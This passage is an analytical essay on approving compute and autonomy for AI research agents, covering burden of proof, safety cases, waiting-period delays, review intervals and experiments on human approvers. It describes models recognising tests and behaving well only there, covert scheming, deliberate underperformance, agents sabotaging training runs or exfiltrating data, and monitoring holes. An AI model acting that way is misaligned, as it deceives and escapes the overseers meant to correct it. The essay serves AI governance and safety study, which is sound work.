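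The number of trials needed also depends on how long each one lasts. If each trial simulates one week and the authorization runs for 13 weeks, a 1% limit on the whole period means a weekly limit of about 0.08%, and the lab needs some 3,900 clean weeks. Even 300 trial weeks at full scale would use 30 million GPU-hours, nearly six years of the lab's requested budget. In practice the lab will run shorter or smaller trials and argue that the results carry over to the authorized work, so the approver has to judge that argument as well as the number of clean trials.

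The best practical reason for a default of no may be that it gives a lab a reason to gather evidence. Under a default of yes, a lab that runs no trials keeps its permissions, and anyone who wants to stop it has to act on weak evidence. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that companies will act on ambiguous evidence. Irving is discussing promises to pause if rivals pause, where the evidence is about the rivals, but the same reluctance would apply to evidence about a company's own agents. Under a default of no, the lab gets no permissions until it has run the trials. This also gives it a reason to choose easy trials and leave out the runs that went badly, so the approver should set the number and kind of trials before the lab begins.

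### When a model can recognise a test

The 3/n bound assumes that agents behave in trials as they would in use. If they instead recognise 90% of the trials as tests and behave perfectly in those, only 30 of 300 clean trials carry any information, and the upper bound on p is 10% instead of 1%. If they recognise every trial, there is no bound. The lab doesn't know what share of the trials the agents recognise, and it can't find out by running more trials of the same kind.

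There is evidence that this happens. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that a new training method cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% of test cases to under 1%. They also found that models often reasoned about being in a test, and that this awareness reduced the covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests. Cotra (2026) complains more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that companies publish alignment benchmark scores while outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

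The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about one version of the problem, in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide its abilities. It expects auditors to catch this by training the model further on AI research tasks and by searching the company's records for signs that the company trained the model to underperform. These checks would help establish what a model can do. It is harder to find out what a capable model will do with ten times the budget when it sees no sign of a test. The lab can review its agents' ordinary work, which they had less reason to take for a test, but they did all of that work under the old budget.

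### What waiting is worth

The approval rule treats the decision as now or never. If a step cannot be undone and more information is on the way, going ahead destroys the option of using that information. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 when writing about whether to develop wild land, and Claude Henry showed it separately the same year when writing about investment. An approver should count the loss of that option against approving, even if the approver is not averse to risk.

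The lab's numbers show how large this loss can be. Suppose the approver thinks there is a 0.8% chance that the monitoring has a hole, which the agents would certainly exploit at the larger budget, and no danger otherwise. The risk is below the 1% limit, so the rule favours approval. The expected result of approving at once is 0.992 × 1 − 0.008 × 99, or 0.20. Now suppose that a three-month investigation would find any hole, and that the delay reduces the gain by a tenth. The lab would then go ahead only if there was no hole, so the expected result of waiting is 0.992 × 0.9, or 0.89, more than four times that of approving at once.

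If the investigation would find only three out of every four holes, waiting still yields 0.69. If it would find none, waiting yields 0.10 and the lab should go ahead now. So an approver who postpones a decision should be able to name what the lab will learn in the meantime. Amodei argues similarly that a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because there was too little to learn from the models of that time.

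Irreversibility matters just as much. If the lab could easily undo any harm, it could grant permission at once, watch what happened and withdraw it if necessary. A change to a compute budget is technically easy to reverse, but reversing it may be painful once the lab depends on its agents. The lab cannot recall a stolen model, and it cannot easily trace a flaw that its agents put into one model and that model passed on to the next.

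None of this is a reason to delay the rules. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator that tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe without harming customers too much or delaying any capability too long. Among the fixed-share rules that Gan tested, committing to one before anyone knew how well safety research would work made the outcome only slightly worse, unless the safety work also made models more capable. The case for waiting is stronger for the agents' permissions than for the limits on them, partly because a regulator can usually amend a rule.

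### The harms of refusal

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects that precaution ignores the harms of refusing. When a regulator keeps a drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe, the delay protects some patients from side effects and leaves others to die of the disease. Sunstein argues that if precaution means avoiding any action that might cause serious harm, it rules out both approving the drug and refusing it, so it gives no guidance.

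The approval rule can account for this objection. Suppose refusing the lab's request does harm H to people outside the lab, such as patients whose treatment arrives later. The limit then rises to (G + H)/(G + L). With G = 1, L = 99 and H = 2, it is 3%, and the lab's 100 clean trials are just enough. The objection is therefore strong against an approver who ignores H, but much weaker against one who estimates H and still finds L far larger. Sunstein himself defends a narrower form of precaution for catastrophic and irreversible harms.

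The size of H depends partly on whether people can undo a refusal. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that they can, because a society that stopped developing something so valuable would be unlikely to forget to start again. On this view, far less is at stake in regulating too much than in regulating too little. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues instead that a pause would probably bring on an AI winter that would be hard to reverse, because rapid progress depends on investors' momentum. wolajacy also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

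The fear of a lasting winter is a forecast of how financial markets would react to an industry-wide halt. Refusing one lab a tenfold budget until the next quarter would not frighten many investors. If every lab met the same refusal for several years, the fear would deserve more weight. A lab can also limit the harm from a refusal. In the pause that Irving recommends, the company moves its researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause.

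Some of the benefit may not even require a slowdown. In Gan's model, a lab that shifts computing power from serving customers to safety research, and does most of that research early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. The resulting probability is within one percentage point of that under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. However, the starting probabilities are assumptions, and so is the rate at which safety research reduces the danger, which people disagree about most.

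In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes restraining AI development from being able to restrain it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers the case for "building the brakes" strong, even for people who do not yet want to use them. Carlsmith also lists ways in which using them could backfire, for example by concentrating power or losing ground to authoritarian states. Carlsmith adds that halting progress is simpler than setting up a body that can approve the next step, particularly between countries, because its evaluators might need to see secret algorithms. This is a practical version of Sunstein's worry. A default of no without a competent approver amounts to a ban, whatever the evidence, and people who had agreed only to a checkpoint would have good reason to complain.

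### What a safety case has to contain

Trials alone rarely meet the burden of proof, so a developer has to explain why the available evidence is enough. This explanation usually takes the form of a safety case, which Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts.

- The scope states which system the case covers, in what setting and with which safeguards.
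- The objectives define "safe enough".
- The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives.
- The evidence supports the arguments.

The reader of a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The developer must not only prove that it followed its own safety framework but also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

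For the hypothetical lab, the scope would be one model with 100,000 GPU-hours a week, under the current monitoring, until 31 March. The objective might be a less than 1% chance that the agents corrupt a training run or move data out of the lab's computers. The lab could argue that the agents have no route to the outside, that the monitor catches most attempts at sabotage, and that the reviewers can keep up when ten times as many experiments produce ten times as many alerts. Its evidence would include attempted break-outs, planted sabotage and the reviewers' logs. The claim about the reviewers would probably be the hardest to support, given how few flagged transcripts reach a person at Anthropic.

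In Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million a year. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 30 million years of operation without such an event to show from experience that the risk is below that threshold, so the case has to rest almost entirely on argument. The sample relies on an inability argument, which holds that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried. This argument suits AI R&D automation poorly, since a lab gives agents more autonomy because they have become more capable. The lab would have to show that its safeguards would hold or that the agents would not misuse their abilities, and both are harder to establish. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that rest on a system's capabilities from claims that it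 is safe only under stated constraints. The lab's case would be of the second kind, so it would no longer hold if someone loosened the monitoring.

The sample also allows for improvement, including a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools. If the system improves by more than this, the developer must write a new case. A default-off authorization could end at the same point, so that its expiry would depend on the evidence.

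### Whether anyone can write one yet

The assessors in the AI Futures Project's August proposal would have to estimate the danger in advance, because a company cannot learn from a catastrophe that it doesn't survive. The project's example starts from a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, which regulation might reduce to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Divided among three companies, the 40% comes to roughly 1% a month each for about 17 months. For comparison, American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. No company could show by trial that its risk was even as low as 1% a month, since that would take 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe, so the assessors would have to rely on their judgement.

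By November the project had published an argument against relying on such judgements for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects that auditors would fall back on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to let progress continue, and that dangerous work would go on with the auditors' approval. Westover also objects that a stop triggered by a dangerous deployment may come too late and doesn't address other dangers, such as the theft of a company's algorithms. A smaller worry is that the system could pause AI for too long.

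If nobody can write a convincing safety case and the default is no, auditors should refuse everything. Westover nevertheless expects approvals, because the assessments are unlikely to produce strong positive evidence of danger, even when the danger is high. A lack of such evidence would lead to approval only if auditors had begun to treat approval as the default. The prediction is therefore that pressure will reverse the burden of proof in practice while the written rule stays the same, as NASA managers reversed it before the Challenger launch in 1986. This is plausible, and a more carefully written safety case would do little to prevent it. Auditors would need to be able to refuse when the evidence is thin without losing their jobs.

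Supporters of safety cases concede much of the technical criticism. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that the method can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers. Yet several of the same researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, admit that full and correct cases are not yet possible. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list open problems, including how to state the main claim, how to measure confidence in an argument and whether future models could deliberately underperform in tests.

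The most thorough recent defence comes from specialists in the safety of aircraft, reactors and similar systems. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash in tests. AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished and to rest on nobody having found anything wrong with it. They warn that this can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They want developers to begin before training, keep a log of hazards and what was done about each one, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

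Feakins and colleagues use the same point to answer Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who objects that safety cases worsen people's reasoning and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is the main activity in a proper safety case. This answers the charge of paper safety well, but it doesn't remove Westover's difficulty, because a developer can keep an excellent log of hazards and still be unable to tell whether a model is hiding its aims.

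If the approver sets L at infinity for extinction, G/(G + L) is zero and no evidence could justify approval. Feakins and colleagues suggest using the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop reducing a risk once further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. This makes a decision possible, but a 5% chance of catastrophe could pass if reducing it to 4% was expensive enough, so an approver would also need a fixed upper limit on risk.

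Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra proposes that outside investigators form their own hypotheses, test them inside the companies and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigator. If the default is no, companies would have a strong reason to let such investigators in. The investigators' reports would also make it more awkward for an approver to approve a weak case.

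Another approach is to ask companies to prove something easier. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log and classify every job on their processors, then publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In the paper's illustration, a company reduces the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capability research, so auditors would still face disputes over borderline jobs, though about smaller questions.

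Lifland also prefers limits on computing power, but wants government to be able to block training runs and internal deployments too. He expects officials' judgements to be contested because the science is immature, but still thinks this would be better than companies weighing the public's risks against their own benefits. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, report that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger likewise favours blocking internal deployment, mostly within a system of risk assessment. Officials with that power would need a rule on who bears the burden of proof, just as company approvers would. Amodei's proposal would place the burden on the officials, since a company could proceed unless government objected.

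## How much time a waiting period buys and how long an authorization should last

When a lab has to wait before it uses a new model for research, its researchers keep using the previous one. The delay to AI progress therefore depends on how much the new model would speed up their work. Suppose it would make the lab's research 25% faster. During a 60-day wait, the lab does work that would have taken 48 days with the new model, so the wait delays it by 12 days. If the new model would have doubled the pace, the delay is 30 days.

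These losses add up over successive models. Ten models that each raise the pace of research by 25% raise it about ninefold, and ten 60-day waits would delay the work by 120 days. Two models that each triple the pace would also raise it ninefold, but their 60-day waits would delay the work by only 80 days. When improvements are small and frequent and the wait is short, the total delay is roughly the length of the wait times the natural logarithm of the overall speed-up. A lab would then lose about one waiting period if its models made research 2.7 times faster, and about two if they made it 7.4 times faster.

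### Estimates of the delay

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over AI research. Lifland used it to estimate delays to two milestones. One is an AI as good as the best human researchers, which would fully automate AI research, and the other is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Their estimates are in the last column below.

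| Wait before each new model may do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The choice of milestone probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of figures. The later the milestone, the more waits the lab has gone through and the more each new model would have sped up its research. For a 14-day wait, the delays to the three milestones are about 1, 2 and 2.6 times the length of the wait. By the rough rule above, that would mean models had made research about 3, 7 and 14 times faster by each milestone. A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only 2.1 times its length, partly because slower research gives each new model a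 smaller lead over the old one.

Parameters may also explain some of the difference. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, while Gould and Bostock's headline result is a single number for each waiting period. Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and makes the generous assumption that it covers every incremental improvement.

Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for. Delaying a pretraining run, as Anthropic has also decided to do, gains even less time if research continues in the meantime. Lifland estimates the effect of a six-week delay at two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates it.

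Limits on computing power could gain more time. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think this delay would probably still be too short to prevent an AI takeover. A cap slows research from the first day, while a waiting period has little effect until new models greatly speed it up. elifland and romeo consider caps about as good as deployment delays, or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

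### What a shared model cannot show

Because both sets of estimates come from one model, their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The model's forecasts also change too quickly to show whether a two-month delay has worked. In November its makers inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. The most bullish of them had put even odds on full automation of AI research before 2029. Now they all expect it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

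Changing one assumption can also move the forecast date more than the whole waiting period does. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model that separates two kinds of research judgement: knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, and knowing whether a better test score means a more useful AI, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both equally fast, the variant puts automation of nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If it improves at the second kind only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. That 20-month difference is at least four times the delay from a 60- to 90-day wait.

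Researchers also disagree about how much of the recent speed-up AI has caused. METR tentatively estimates 80%. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that it is under half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, which also speeds up research. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a new model doubled the lab's effective research labour and its computing power stayed the same, progress would be only 46% faster. A 60-day wait would then set the lab back 19 days instead of 30. Tadepalli's argument is therefore a reason to prefer limits on computing power to limits on which model a lab may use.

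Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more confident that AI will soon automate AI research than that progress will then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. If a shortage does slow progress, a waiting period will buy little time, but it will also be less needed. Cheating would make the estimates unreliable in every case. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could run a forbidden model on processors that nobody monitors, so even a rule about internal deployment depends on auditors knowing how the company uses its computing power.

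### Whether so short a delay matters

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control of its AI and that all progress stops during each wait. The waits would then delay the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls both assumptions optimistic, and the second clearly is, since research continues with the older model. His figure is more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37 days.

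So the critics and the modellers agree that the delay is short. Häggström would welcome three extra months if the only alternative were no delay, but he thinks Anthropic could give up the project. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, even if its competitors do not. The shortness of the delay alone will not persuade someone that Anthropic should give up the project if they think the danger is much lower or that a less careful rival would take its place.

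How much safety a few months can add is also very uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario in which halving the monthly danger takes 2.9 months, even if a lab puts all its computing power into safety research. Gan fitted that figure to the AI Futures Project's own judgements. At that rate, the 126-day delay would allow about one and a half halvings. The scenario's lab needs nearly six, or at least 17 months, to bring the danger of its final model under a ceiling of roughly 1% a month. A lab under a waiting period would probably achieve much less than one and a half, because it has no duty to put any extra computing power into safety. Slower progress also keeps each model in use for longer, and Gan counts every month of use as a danger.

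The better defence of a 14-day wait is that it gives a company practice. Lifland makes this point, and the AI Futures Project argues that early trials build the know-how for stricter limits and set a precedent for them. Even a short wait requires Anthropic to decide which tasks count as capability research, keep the new model out of them and plan its tests to fit the wait. If this doesn't work, it would be better to find out in a two-week trial than in a nine-month one.

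The wait is also a good time to decide whether to permit use of the new model, because no research team depends on it yet and refusing permission disrupts less than withdrawing it later would. But Anthropic's wait ends whether or not anyone makes that decision. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) notes that a wait could instead last until the developer meets some condition, but prefers a fixed number of days, perhaps starting at 10 and rising to 90. Under this proposal, the count starts when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and until it ends the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The developer can keep training the model in the meantime, which reduces both the burden of the wait and the delay it causes.

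### How often to review an authorization

An authorization should last long enough for someone to review it properly, but not so long that the agents become much more capable than they were when it was granted. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months.

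| Time between reviews | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold |

Suppose the hypothetical lab approves the larger budget for agents with a time horizon of 24 hours, or three working days. If it reviews the permission once a year and keeps putting its newest model into the agents, the horizon will be about 240 hours, or six working weeks, by the next review. An approver who accepted three-day tasks may not be comfortable with six-week ones.

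A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't mean tenfold more danger, because the measure suits tasks with checkable answers and models are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's figures are for public models, and a lab's internal models may be ahead of those.

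Annual reviews look too rare, then, but a serious review takes time. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, long enough for time horizons to grow 1.6-fold. If the lab's authorization lasts 13 weeks and its review takes 11, the review has to begin after only two weeks of use. A six-month authorization would leave 15 weeks of records to examine before the review began, but the horizon would more than triple before it expired. A review of one permission could be much quicker, since METR was studying a whole company's pace of research. But *Optimal stopping* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that thorough tests are becoming longer and more expensive while companies leave less time for them. Some tests now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and a test with too small a budget can underestimate what a model can do. annawang adds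 that short tests are more likely to miss problems involving memory, long tasks or swarms of agents, which matter more as models improve.

Reviews therefore need to happen more often as progress speeds up and take longer as models get stronger. A lab could partly ease this conflict by keeping reviewers in place all year, so that they don't have to learn how the lab works for each review. It could also renew authorizations for a few months after a limited check of what had changed and do thorough reviews less often, though the thorough reviews might then stop altogether.

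### Expiry by date or by capability

Setting a fixed expiry date requires guessing how fast AI will improve. Suppose the lab grants its agents the larger budget for six months. If time horizons double every 7.2 months, half as fast as now, they will grow 1.8-fold in that time. If they double every 1.8 months, twice as fast as now, they will grow tenfold. With a fixed term, the lab would review too often when progress is slow and too rarely when it is fast.

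Instead, the permission could end when the agents' time horizon has doubled since approval, which would take 3.6 months at the current rate. If progress became twice as fast, the permission would end in half the time, and if progress stalled, the lab would not have to repeat a review needlessly. annawang would similarly start a new wait whenever a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a series of small improvements could together trigger one.

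elifland and romeo draw a related distinction between a lag, under which a lab may use models that are old enough, and a freeze, under which it may not use any model above a set capability. A lag lets every model through eventually. A freeze holds until someone raises the limit, so it forces a decision that a lag doesn't. A permission that ends at a doubling of capability works like a freeze whose limit rises only with each approval.

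If a permission expires when models reach a set capability, someone has to measure that capability, whereas anyone can tell when a date has passed. If the lab doesn't test its new models, or tests them badly, the permission may never end. An imprecise measure could also end it by chance. The AI Futures Project suggests that government measure capability, using a broad index such as Epoch AI's and including some private tests that companies can't prepare for. Time horizon may not be the best measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

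It seems best to use both a time limit and a capability limit. The lab could let its agents keep the larger budget for six months or until their time horizon doubles, whichever comes first. It could also require an outside measurement before any new model joins the agents, and end the permission if nobody has made one. The people who want the larger budget would then lose it if the test were late or missing, and they are also best placed to arrange the test.

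## Experiments on people who are asked to approve

A default-off authorization is useful only if the person deciding on the renewal is prepared to refuse. Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to requests for approval, including whether they go along with a preset answer, stand by their own earlier choices, and check what a machine tells them. In 2026 Anthropic added a large experiment and usage data on how people answer permission requests from AI agents. Most subjects in this research were individuals with little at stake, whereas an approver in a lab has colleagues who want them to approve.

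### The pull of a preset answer

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the state counted newcomers as donors unless they objected, 82% chose to be donors. When it counted them as non-donors unless they signed up, 42% did. Changing the preset answer took one mouse click, so effort explains little of the gap. Psychologists call this tendency to keep the preset option the default effect.

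The effect is probably real but much smaller than that. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment as part of a study of 1,920 Americans. Under the first rule, 73.5% agreed to be donors, compared with 62.5% under the second, a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 40. Of those who had to choose without a preset answer, 69.7% agreed.

Chandrashekar and colleagues also tested something close to a default-off authorization. They told some participants that their consent would last only three years and that they would then have to reconfirm it. Among 954 participants, 70.3% consented when consent was temporary and 65.8% when it was permanent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small effect is still possible. If people do grant a permission more readily when it will expire, that would cancel part of the benefit of an end date.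 The experiment ended long before anyone had to reconfirm, so it does not show how people handle renewal.

Larger reviews disagree about the usual size of default effects. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, a preset answer moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no choice. In 46 datasets the preset clearly made people more likely to choose that answer, in ten it made no clear difference, and in two it made them less likely to. The researchers checked for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones, and found no sign that it had inflated the average.

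Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, found much smaller effects in a broader set of studies. A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, and a default is one example. After correction for publication bias, the average effect of all nudges fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. Because this group also includes other techniques, the corrected effect of defaults alone could be larger or smaller.

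The correction has also been criticized because it assumes that true effects spread evenly around their average. An average near zero would then imply that nudges backfire almost as often as they work, although 91% of the published estimates are positive. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) drops that assumption and puts the average of the positive results at 0.37, with a range of 0.14 to 0.60. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, considers both the original and the corrected averages meaningless because the studies differ too much. This seems right for an AI lab, since knowing the average effect across organ donation, cafeteria food and pensions is less useful than knowing what makes a default strong or weak.

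Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger effects when people took the preset answer as a recommendation or as the status quo. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments in which people with little time to decide relied more on presets that favour taking an action.

Defaults also weaken when people have time and a reason to act against them. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed nine American retirement plans and found that automatic enrollment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. The earlier estimate was 2.2%, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. Many employees changed jobs and withdrew the money. Some plans also raised contributions automatically unless the employee objected, and only 40% of employees with that default let the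 first increase go ahead.

Suppose the hypothetical lab's permission for 100,000 GPU-hours a week ends on 31 March. Expiry is the formal default, but the research teams have been using the larger budget for months, so everyone involved sees it as the status quo. If the head of research attaches a draft renewal, the draft amounts to a recommendation. Both of the influences that Jachimowicz and colleagues identified then favour renewal. The teams are also far more motivated than someone filling in an online survey, and will not let the permission lapse through inertia. An end date probably does little to make the approver more inclined to refuse. It is mainly useful for making the teams come back with evidence, as the burden of proof requires.

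The wording of the question on a renewal form may matter as much as the preset answer. When Chandrashekar and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys, the preset answer made no detectable difference, but 91.7% agreed when the option read "Notify me" and 28.9% when it read "Do NOT notify me". When the researchers offered information about organ donation instead, the pattern reversed, with 24.9% agreeing under the positive wording and 64.6% under the negative. Some participants may have misread the double negative. A lab should ask its approver a plain question with no answer filled in, and send the papers early enough for the approver to read them.

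### Standing by an earlier decision

An approver who granted the larger budget in October may find it hard to refuse a renewal in March, since refusing could look like admitting a mistake. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it themselves.

In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw had 240 business students play a company executive. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive extra research money, and the other half learned that a previous executive had chosen. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and gave them another $20 million to divide. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the chosen division an average of between $8 million and $9.5 million.

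Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists that failure along with a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw.

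Better evidence comes from people with real money at stake, though it is not experimental. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks for nine years and reported in 1997 that banks were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after senior managers had left. New managers may have had less reason to defend the loans. They may also have been blaming their predecessors early, while that was easy, or the bad loans may have been why the old managers left.

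In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw tested ways to reduce escalation. People who expected to answer for how they made a decision put less into a failing choice, while those who expected to answer for its results put in more. This would be useful guidance for a review board if it were reliable, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did not find the effects in 2021 when they followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, so they ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records the replication as a failure.

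Another remedy is to have somebody else make the second decision. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organization, because most earlier research had used students, and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*). A lab has reason to use a new approver at each renewal even if escalation is weak, because it loses only the time a newcomer needs to learn the file, and the newcomer may ask questions that the first approver stopped asking. If escalation is strong, the lab also avoids a serious bias.

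### Checking a machine's work

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of seeking or weighing other information. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 with 80 students in a simulated flight task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had an aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to report, while students without an aid missed 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

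Accountability might make people check automation more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues base their proposal for comprehension audits partly on this idea, citing work that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1996. In simulated flights, students and airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But in the fuller report on the 25 pilots, published in 1998, the accountability that the experimenters imposed made no significant difference. The more careful pilots were those who already felt responsible, and they may have been more conscientious in general.

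Imposed accountability worked better on students than on professional pilots. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Pilots may have had little room to respond because their job already makes them accountable, and the same could be true of an experienced safety official. Based on this experiment, a newly appointed approver should probably be held accountable for accuracy, since an approver judged mainly on how quickly requests go through has a reason to check less.

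*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* points out that earlier experiments were mostly single laboratory sessions on tasks with known right answers. It reports a ten-month forecasting tournament in which researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand participants to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for reasoning well, and the gap grew with time. This conflicts with Simonson and Staw's advice. However, forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Someone who approves a tenfold compute budget may not learn for years, or ever, whether the agents put a flaw into the next model, so a lab may have to judge its approvers mostly on how they reached their decisions.

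Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest recent experiment on reviewing AI output. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask for permission before each action. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved.

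Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The check blocked 800 commands that testers let through, and testers refused six that it allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These figures probably overstate how careless people are with their own work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, had no codebase of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing there could do damage. Anthropic also published the results to justify a change to its own product. The fall from 17% to 5% might partly reflect who the testers were, if hasty ones got through more requests before the dangerous one appeared. Still, a 13.6% refusal rate is so low that even a large correction would leave most of the dangerous commands approved.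 Adding reviewers would not help much. Three people who each caught 13.6% independently would together catch about 36%, and people working under the same conditions tend to miss the same things.

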